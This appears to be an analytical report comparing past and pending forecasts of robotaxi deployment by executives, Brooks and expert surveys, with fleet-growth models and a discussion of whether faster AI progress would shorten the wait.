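| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for half of Americans by the end of 2025 | A handful of cities by July 2026 | Nearly a year late so far |

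For a decade, Musk's dates for driverless cars were always a year or two away, so listeners could learn almost nothing from them about when to expect the cars. Brooks listed several of these dates in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019. Besides the two in the table, Musk had said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In response to Musk's forecast of a million cars, Brooks predicted that there would be no Tesla taxis without safety drivers on 31 December 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, joked that he would eat the million cars if they appeared, which they did not.

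Waymo's fleet plans were more modest but also failed. *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) promised up to 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day. That would require 50 trips per car each day, but a Waymo now makes about 18, so 20,000 cars would provide only about 360,000. Hubbard puts Waymo's rides in California, where most of its business is, at about 51,000 a day in September 2026. Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five years later than it once expected to reach that number with Jaguars alone.

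In 2016, when Urmson was running Google's car project, he gave a range of three to thirty years for the arrival of driverless cars. He said both ends were partly right, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. He was right about that, though such a wide range was unlikely to be wrong. His narrower guesses did worse. He had once hoped his son wouldn't need a driving licence by 2020, and in 2019, as head of the truck company Aurora, he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles on the road within five years. Waymo and Tesla together have fewer than 6,000 today.

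### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of those about cars, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event comes twenty years late or never. For example, Brooks marked himself correct for predicting that no freeway would have a lane where driverless cars drove fast and close together before 2024, and nobody was planning to build one. His good score is therefore better evidence of his caution, which was rare in 2018, than of his ability to date events precisely.

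The events that did happen are a better test of Brooks's forecasts. He expected the first driverless taxis in a major city no earlier than 2021, and San Franciscans were paying for driverless rides in 2022. He expected them in ten cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached ten in early 2026. Both dates are very close if rides with remote assistance count as driverless. The second is a looser match because Brooks had specified cars that people would also drive themselves at other times. He now thinks that kind of sharing is unlikely before 2050, and says he was taken in by Musk's hype.

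His worst mistake was expecting a long gap between the first services, which would use marked stops like buses, and driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them off anywhere, as Uber does. He thought the second stage would take until at least 2032, but the two arrived almost together. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He marked the forecast "hemming and hawing", his label for such cases, rather than wrong, because humans were still involved.

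In August 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition of driverless taxis for his forecast that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would have them before 2028. Services with remote assistance now count, but those with a safety driver in the front seat or a chase car still don't. He declared the forecast correct 18 months early, arguing that Waymo could not grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had 15 cities by October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, which still looks unlikely.

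He hasn't applied the relaxed definition to the 2032 forecast, which he still lists as open. If he did, that forecast would be wrong, or mostly wrong. Waymo still chooses its own stopping places, so he can fairly say that it doesn't yet go everywhere a taxi does. But relaxing the definition only for forecasts whose results wouldn't change is too kind to the forecaster.

### How AI researchers ranked the tasks

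Executives and Brooks made forecasts only about driverless cars, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports researchers' forecasts for many kinds of work, so driving can be compared with the rest. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those they invited. The table shows when, in the researchers' combined forecast, AI would have an even chance of matching people at each task.

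| Task | Even chance by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold, but none is known to match a person's speed and quality |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Done on a few highway routes, at a loss |
| Work in retail | 2031 | Not done |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | No known case of AI doing it alone |
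| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not done; surgeons control the robots |
| Do publishable mathematics research | About 2060 | Largely done |

The surveyed researchers expected mathematics to come last of the seven tasks, but it came second. They put even the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, at around 2050. The survey's definition of mathematics research required AI to routinely think of theorems as well as prove them. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't strictly meet that definition, but few people would now guess that meeting it will take another 33 years.

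The researchers made the opposite error with laundry, which they expected AI to master first and which it still hasn't. Apart from laundry and mathematics, the predicted order has held so far. Essays came first, driverless trucks have started, and retail work, bestsellers and surgery are still to come. Moravec would have predicted the two big errors, because the researchers seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people.

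The survey's forecast for truck driving looks like one of its better ones. Respondents were asked when machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. Researchers who had studied in Europe, North America and Asia all put the date between 2026 and 2029, while their dates for surgery differed by up to 15 years between regions. Aurora's losses suggest that machines will not be cheaper than human drivers until a little after 2027, but the forecast is likely to be off by a few years, compared with decades for mathematics.

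More experts and more evidence didn't correct the ranking of tasks by difficulty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after GPT-4 had come out. They gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, and to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in three years.

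### Testing the explanations

The usual explanation is that forecasters saw a good demonstration and took it for a nearly finished product. This fits outsiders and many investors better than it fits Musk. Tesla's video of late 2016 suggested that its software only needed fine-tuning, but *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that a lead engineer later told a court that the company had doctored the video at Musk's request. If so, the video can't have misled him. Waymo's plans rested on more than a demonstration. *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo’ Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the company was carrying selected riders near Phoenix with no test driver at the wheel. Its mistake was to take success in a few easy suburbs as a sign that tens of thousands of cars would soon follow.

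Rare cases explain more of the missed forecasts. Musk knew about them but misjudged how long they would take to solve. In July 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla was "very close to level five autonomy" and had only "many small problems" left, which he called the long tail. A Gizmodo writer replied that those small problems were the whole difficulty, giving the example of mud on a camera lens.

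In October 2024 he said Teslas would "soon" go 10,000 miles between critical interventions. Judging by owners' logs, they were then going about 125. Closing that gap takes 1.9 nines, where each nine is a tenfold improvement, and would take more than six years at the 0.3 nines a year that Tesla and Waymo have averaged. Tesla has improved faster than that since, but by June 2026 its cars were going 1,950 miles in the logs, about a fifth of the distance he promised. Rare cases explain much less about Waymo after 2020, when cost did more to hold back its fleet.

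Commercial motives may have influenced these forecasts, but that is hard to prove. Tesla does gain from optimism. In July 2026 its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings, largely on the promise of robotaxis and humanoid robots. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that the shares fell almost 10% the day after Musk and his executives spoke more cautiously on an earnings call. The fall cut Tesla's market value by more than $140 billion. Such losses give executives a strong reason to predict early dates.

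Commercial motive probably explains why Musk kept repeating his forecast after it had failed, but it doesn't explain why so many other people believed something similar in 2017. If motive were the main cause, people with nothing to sell should have done much better. The surveyed researchers did do much better on trucks. But *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), a review of published forecasts, found that studies from before 2019 were also more optimistic than later ones, and Urmson gained nothing by hoping that his son could skip the driving test. Waymo has the same motive as Tesla, and its record is mixed. By the end of February it had opened service in the five new cities it promised for 2026, but it has fallen well short of the larger target it set that month.

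Unlike the other causes, vague definitions mostly make a forecast hard to score, because a word like "soon" sets no date to check. Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover gave different deadlines for the same deal on the same day. Waymo wrote of the next few years, while Jaguar Land Rover (2018) wrote of the first two years of production, with the cars joining the fleet from 2020. It can also be unclear what counts as a robotaxi. In July 2026 Tesla reported 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, but only 15% of them had no safety monitor in the car.

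The wording of a question can also change the forecast. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone had a given chance of happening, and the other half for its chance of happening by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. An error of a few years in a forecast for driverless cars is therefore not very surprising.

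### Where the sceptics went wrong

Sceptics have mostly been right that the next promised date would slip, but they have been less good at predicting what would happen instead. In March 2025 Brooks predicted that only Waymo and Zoox would decide whether driverless cars succeeded in the United States over the next ten years. In January 2026 he added that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that realistic deployment of a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years away and might never happen.

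The prediction about the steering wheel was wrong, since Cybercabs were carrying paying passengers in Austin eight months later. Whether Tesla's service counts as "real" is still debatable. On 3 September Tesla reported a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 six weeks earlier (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), but Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two days, and in July Tesla's service was often limited to the outskirts of cities.

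Brooks expected Waymo to grow, but not as much as it did. In August 2026 he wrote that he believed Waymo would reach ten cities that year. It had already begun carrying riders in its tenth city in February, and was in 14 by early September, as Compton reported. Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in some of those cities, which may be why he didn't count them.

In 2019 Brooks expected driverless cars to need "all sorts of changes to infrastructure", and communication between vehicles. The Gizmodo writer likewise expected special lanes, or whole sections of cities redesigned for the cars. Waymo instead learned to drive on San Francisco's streets as they were, among double-parked vans and jaywalkers. The sceptics were right that cars couldn't yet cope with ordinary streets, but they extrapolated from those failures, as optimists had from demonstrations, and wrongly concluded that the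 streets would have to change.

### How large a correction

Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed for it shows how far off each forecast was. Musk allowed two years in 2015, and Tesla needed about ten for even a small driverless service, a factor of five. Waymo and Jaguar allowed about four years for 20,000 cars. More than eight years have passed and Waymo has a fifth of that number, so the factor is already above two. For the near end of Urmson's range, the factor is about 1.5. It is about a half for Brooks's taxi that stops anywhere and about a quarter for the survey's mathematics forecast, since both events came sooner than forecast.

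When a company promises a large fleet by a certain year, it seems reasonable to at least double the remaining time and to allow for a good chance that the fleet never appears. Musk's dates have needed a larger correction. A promise to open in a named city within months needs much less correction, judging by Waymo's launches this year. If a sceptic's "not before" date needs correcting, it should probably move earlier.

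These factors are rough, and the older ones may not suit new forecasts because forecasters have already adjusted. The European review cites optimistic studies that expected Level 4 vehicles by 2025, while a forecast from 2023 puts the first commercial sales in the 2030s and extensive use after 2045. Musk was also more guarded in July 2026. Doubling the wait until a date that a forecaster has already pushed back may give a date that is too late. Forecasts of nothing commercial before 2030 were already too late, if robotaxis count.

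The failures of twenty executives in 2017 also count as closer to one observation than to twenty, because the executives were reading the same news, watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors, and the same few obstacles stopped nearly all of them. If cheap lidar and better neural networks had come five years earlier, many of the twenty would have been right together. People also remember these failures because a chart of missed dates is more fun to share than a list of launches that happened on time. In mathematics, where the same survey allows a comparison, the experts' predicted dates were decades too late.

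## What each view implies for the date of wide deployment

To get a date from a judgement about how hard driving is, a forecaster also has to know how fast the remaining difficulty is shrinking. Only two of the four views offer a way to measure that. People who blame the reliability standard can use the pace of reliability gains, about 0.3 nines a year, and people who blame cost and law can use the growth of fleets. The other two views compare driving with general AI or with housework, so their dates depend on when general AI arrives or when AI can do housework.

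| View | Level 4 in more cities | Privately owned driverless cars | Level 5 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving requires much of general AI | Continues, with people handling the odd cases | About when general AI arrives, because owners want to go everywhere | About when general AI arrives | Cars that drive well in unprepared places long before AI can do most desk jobs |
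| Driving is easier than most physical work | Before robots that do general housework | Also before them | No clear prediction | Robots doing housework alone in unfamiliar homes while robotaxis still cover only parts of big cities |
| Driving is hard because of the reliability it must reach | First where a stopped car does little harm; freeways later | Around 2031 at Tesla's long-run pace | Last, because the car can't avoid the worst miles or ask for help | Years of extra driving with no gain in nines, or several nines gained in one year |
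| Cost, law and organisation set the pace | As fast as companies can pay for depots and get permits | When states allow it and a company accepts liability | Perhaps never, because few people would pay for the last few roads | Cheap cars and willing states, but still small fleets |

If driving anywhere takes something close to general AI, forecasts of general AI are also forecasts of Level 5, and they differ by decades. In spring 2026 researchers asked a panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert who assumed it would happen said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy,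 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level AI or better by 2026 to 2029. Driving takes much less than mastery of every desk job, so the panel's dates are more useful as outer limits for when Level 5 will arrive than as forecasts of it.

Murphy and colleagues came closer to asking about Level 5 directly. They described three possible worlds at the end of 2030 and asked which one AI would most resemble. Level 5 robotaxis exist in the "moderate" and "rapid" worlds but not in the "slow" one. The average expert gave the slow world 28%. The remaining 72% isn't the experts' probability of Level 5 cars by 2030, because each description also covers novels, laboratories and dishwashers, and a panellist could choose the moderate world while doubting its robotaxis.

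Ranking driving as easier than housework implies only which will be automated first, and even that order is doubtful. Brooks doesn't expect a robot that can get around almost any American home to be available before 2030 as an expensive product, or before 2035 as an affordable one. If driving is easier, driverless cars should be common by then. But Sergey Levine argues that household robots can improve faster despite having the harder task, which would reverse the order.

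Reliability gives the most definite date for private cars. Tesla aims to let customers stop supervising by the middle of 2027, which Dow takes to mean the second quarter. Judging by owners' logs, in June 2026 Tesla was 1.4 nines short of the reliability at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. To close that gap in a year, Tesla would have to improve nearly five times as fast as its long-run average. It could meet a weaker version of the target by letting owners stop supervising in only a few cities. That would still be a Level 4 product, but it wouldn't replace the family car for most people.

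If cost and law set the pace, fleets should grow fastest where rules are loose and cars are cheap. Tesla builds its own cars and runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which Kothari describes as having fewer restrictions than other states, yet it has only about 1,300 robotaxis. Either the software isn't ready for more or Tesla is choosing to wait, and in both cases something other than permits or the price of a car is limiting the fleet.

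### How long growth would take

Another way to estimate a date is to extend the growth of today's fleets. A fleet of N₀ cars that multiplies by g every year reaches N cars after

t = ln(N / N₀) / ln g years.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. If that number doubles every year, it will reach 2.9 million, or about 1% of the vehicles in the United States, in spring 2036.

Since 2024 the fleet has grown faster than that on average, but most of the growth came early. Waymo had about 700 cars in August 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s Waymo robotaxi unit doubles its paid rides in three months*. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These figures imply that the fleet grew 2.3-fold a year. But Waymo already had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, according to Sherwood News,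 so the fleet has grown by at most about 55% a year since then. The forecasting company FutureSearch counted 3,871 cars in June 2026, which implies growth of about 43% a year from June to November.

Counting vehicles understates how much travel robotaxis provide, because a Waymo drives about 50,000 miles a year and the average American vehicle about 11,000. If a Waymo has a rider aboard for only 52% of its miles, as in California this summer, it carries people for about 26,000 miles a year. At that rate, about 1.26 million robotaxis could provide 1% of American car travel, fewer than half of the 2.9 million. They would also provide 1% of passenger miles, as long as a robotaxi carries as many people per trip as a private car. Waymo's cars have been driving more since then, about six million miles a week in late November by FutureSearch's figures. That may not add many miles with riders, since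 most of the extra miles in California over the summer were empty.

Wide deployment needs fewer cars still, because it depends on whether people can get a ride rather than on robotaxis' share of the country's driving. Most Americans can already hail an Uber or a Lyft, yet Murphy and colleagues estimate that all American ride-hailing amounts to about 13.6 million trips a day. At Waymo's 18 rides per car per day, about 151,000 robotaxis could provide a fifth of those trips. A fleet that size could plausibly serve most large metropolitan areas, where a little over half of Americans live, though wide deployment has no exact threshold. The table starts from 4,488 cars in November 2026.

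| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | A fifth of ride-hailing (151,000 cars) | 1% of car travel (1.26 million) | 1% of vehicles (2.9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | August 2024 to November 2026 | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Doubling | Assumed | 2031 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 55% | December 2025 to November 2026 | 2034 | 2039 | 2041 |
| 43% | June to November 2026 | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |

Adding Tesla's 1,300 cars would bring each date forward by four to nine months. The dates differ much more from row to row, so the date depends mostly on whether the slowdown of 2026 is temporary. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* describes optimists who expect reliable and affordable driverless cars by 2030. For that to happen, growth would have to speed up again and exceed its average since 2024.

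### What could bend the curve

Exponential growth can't continue if a company adds a fixed number of cars each year. BCG (2026), a consultancy, finds that robotaxi operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year in a city after launching there. At 300 a year in each of Waymo's 15 cities, the fleet would take more than 30 years to reach 151,000 cars. In 50 cities, it would take about ten years. Under this limit, the date of wide deployment nationally depends on how many cities a company can open at once.

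BCG's figure describes how operators have behaved so far, and Waymo intends to go much faster. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company will spend some of the $5 billion it borrowed on reaching 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. That means adding about 15,500 cars in 13 months, or around 1,000 for each city it now serves. The plan already looks behind schedule, because its interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 would require another 3,500 in six weeks, and Waymo added only about 600 between June and November. Hyundai might ease the shortage of cars, since Sherwood News mentions reports that it could supply Waymo with 50,000. Those cars could provide about 7% of American ride-hailing at present usage.

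A limit on permission works more like a ceiling. If companies may put at most K cars on the road, growth slows as the fleet N approaches that number:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where r is the growth rate when the fleet is small. A ceiling far above the target hardly matters. If K is twice the target, the fleet arrives one doubling time late, which is a year for a fleet that doubles annually. If K is below the target, the fleet never gets there.

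Even without New York and Illinois, the United States has room for a large number of robotaxis. In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that some cities take only months to go from mapping to paid rides, while others take much longer, especially where the city or state has no rules for robotaxis (*Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, Claims Journal, 2026). As long as plenty of willing cities remain, a delay in one affects the order of launches more than the national total.

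A safety failure can stop growth everywhere at once, as Waymo found in November. A software update had let its cars back onto freeways at the end of July, but it hadn't solved the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), the second such halt of the year.

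Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel study, considered this kind of setback. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says an accident and a backlash from regulators could bring "a year of flat growth". His median forecast was that Level 4 cars would provide 17.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, which he got by doubling their share every year. One flat year would cut that to 8.6%.

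Safety is more likely to limit expansion as fleets grow. If a fleet doubles while its failure rate per mile stays the same, the number of failures doubles, and more of them reach the police and the news. To keep the yearly number steady while its fleet doubles every year, a company has to halve its failure rate every year, a gain of 0.3 nines. Waymo and Tesla have averaged that pace. A fivefold expansion in 14 months would require about 0.6 nines a year, twice as fast.

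Waymo has recently done better than this standard on minor crashes. It reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles, according to Hubbard. Its trouble with freeway construction zones, which is why it stopped driving on freeways, hasn't improved in the same way.

### Forecasts still pending

Companies have the most to gain from early dates. Kothari notes that Musk's pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation. In the month that Waymo raised $16 billion, Mawakana forecast that it would provide over a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Banks and consultancies such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey advise the industry, so they also have an interest in its success, though a weaker one. McKinsey's *Where to next?* surveys people who work on driverless cars. Large companies fund the World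 Economic Forum, which published *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Brooks sells warehouse robots and has a reputation for caution to protect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, have less at stake, though some of the panel's experts work in industry. In one small Manifold market, traders bet on when a member of the public will first take a driverless ride in London with nobody from the company in the car. Mantic reproduces this market as it stood in May 2026.

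| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's co-chief executive (Claims Journal) | Paid rides a week in the US | Over 1 million by the end of 2026 |
| Waymo (DiMauro) | Cars in its fleet | 20,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Tesla (Dow) | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Expert panel (Murphy and colleagues) | Share of US ride-hailing trips in cars at Level 4 or above | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 |
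| Superforecasters (same study) | Same | 2% in 2027, 8% in 2030 |
| General public (same study) | Same | 5% in 2027, 12% in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | US robotaxis, and their share of ride-hailing | 35,000 and about 8%, in 2030 |
| Industry survey (McKinsey) | Large-scale robotaxi service worldwide | 2030 |
| Same survey | City pilots of Level 4 in private cars | 2032 |
| World Economic Forum | Cities worldwide with large numbers of robotaxis | 40 to 80 by 2035 |
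| Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 |
| Brooks | Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | Not before 2035 |
| Manifold traders (Mantic) | First driverless public ride in London | A little over 60% by the end of June 2027 |

Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million rides a week. Its public figure has stayed at about half a million since March. FutureSearch calls the target "highly improbable" and expects the next official figure, due early in 2027, to be about 650,000, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Even a million would be only about 1% of American ride-hailing.

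The experts' forecast of 7% for 2027 also looks too high. It would require about 6.7 million rides a week, 13 times Waymo's public figure. If Waymo had 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and kept each as busy as today, they would provide about 2.5 million rides a week, or 2.6%. The superforecasters' 2% is therefore more realistic, but it still depends on Waymo coming close to its plan or on a large contribution from Tesla.

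The median expert gave a 25% chance that the share in 2030 would exceed 35%, and a 25% chance that it would be below 8%. One panellist, reasoning from Waymo's growth at the time, expected 3,500 cars in 2026 and 104,000 by the end of 2030, carrying 18% of trips. Waymo's fleet is now ahead of that forecast, but 104,000 cars would each need to give about 24 rides a day to carry 18% of trips, and Waymo's cars give at most 18 rides a day.

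Goldman Sachs made its forecast when about 1,500 robotaxis were operating commercially in the United States. There are now roughly 5,800, counting Waymo's and Tesla's, and reaching 35,000 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 55% a year, the same as Waymo's recent pace. The 8% share is harder to believe, because each of the 35,000 cars would have to give about 31 rides a day. At 18 rides a day, they would carry less than 5% of trips.

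Brooks's forecast for 50 cities looks likely to hold. In February, Waymo (2026) was preparing to open in 20 or more extra cities, including Tokyo and London, and opening in all of them would bring its total to about 26. BCG estimates that setting up charging, parking and staff takes up to two years for an American city, so an operator that hasn't begun this work would struggle to open in dozens more before 2028. Brooks's forecast for Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport concerns something closer to ordinary taxi service, since a car that serves every street has to handle the difficult ones.

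Forecasts for private cars are later and vaguer. In McKinsey's survey, the expected date for city pilots slipped from 2030 to 2032. Goldman Sachs expects Level 4 cars to make up about 2.5% of new cars sold worldwide in 2030. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so at that share private Level 4 cars would take about seven years to reach 1% of vehicles on American roads. The World Economic Forum expects assisted cars, which still need a driver, to dominate new sales through 2035 and beyond. Tesla's target of mid-2027 looks very early compared with these dates, even if its first version works in only a few places.

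### Whether faster AI would shorten the wait

Over the past year and a half, general AI has progressed much faster than the panel forecast, but robotaxis have not. In 2025 the median expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Waymo reported 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025. Doubling every year would have brought that to about 750,000 by November 2026, but FutureSearch estimates the actual figure at 550,000 to 700,000.

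Mayland had expected AI's capabilities to advance faster than companies could deploy them. He compares AI progress to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another. He was also more optimistic than most of the panel about mathematics, giving AI a 40% chance of achieving the Millennium result by 2030.

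How much AI speeds up a launch depends on how much of the work it can do. BCG estimates that mapping, testing and the final launch in a new city take 6 to 18 months, and expects AI eventually to handle some of these tasks completely, but AI can't dig trenches for charging cables. If a company spends two years on infrastructure and then 18 months on the rest, AI that eliminated those 18 months would shorten the launch from 42 months to 24. If the company does both at once, the launch takes 24 months with or without AI. Waymo's quickest launches took less time than this, so these figures are at the high end, but the same reasoning applies to any step that has to wait for construction.

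AI would help engineering the most. Waymo took ten weeks to return to freeways after the first halt in 2026, and AI that writes code and searches driving logs could find and fix the cause of a failure much sooner. Better simulations of road closures might also have exposed the remaining faults before the cars met real closures. If AI doubled the pace of improvement from 0.3 to 0.6 nines a year, Tesla would close its gap of 1.4 nines in a little over two years, in late 2028, instead of four and a half years.

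AI can speed up only part of validation. Engineers can test new software on thousands of simulated road closures overnight, but gathering evidence about deaths still requires real driving. At six million miles a week, Waymo would need about 45 weeks to cover the 272 million miles needed to establish a clean record on fatal crashes, however good its AI became. A larger fleet would shorten that time, but Waymo would have to buy more cars.

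Faster AI progress would speed up factories, depots and legislatures least. AI might help to design a cheaper sensor or draft a permit application, but a factory has to make the sensor and an official has to approve the permit. California's DMV decides when Waymo may use the state's freeways again, and it will want evidence from the road. Faster AI progress would therefore bring wide deployment much closer if reliability is the main obstacle, but would help much less if cost and law are. If driving everywhere requires general AI, that AI would supply the missing ability, but companies would still have to make it run on a car's computer and deploy the cars.

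Tesla is the main exception, because its customers already own the cars. Mayland thought his forecast might prove too low if Musk managed to "flip a switch" and turn a large number of existing cars into robotaxis. If better AI produced software that could drive those cars safely, Tesla could send it out as an update, and driverless cars could pass 1% of American vehicles in weeks rather than years, making the growth table irrelevant. The software would have to run on the older computers already in the cars, the states would have to allow it, and Tesla would have to accept responsibility for crashes in cars that it doesn't own, clean or maintain.
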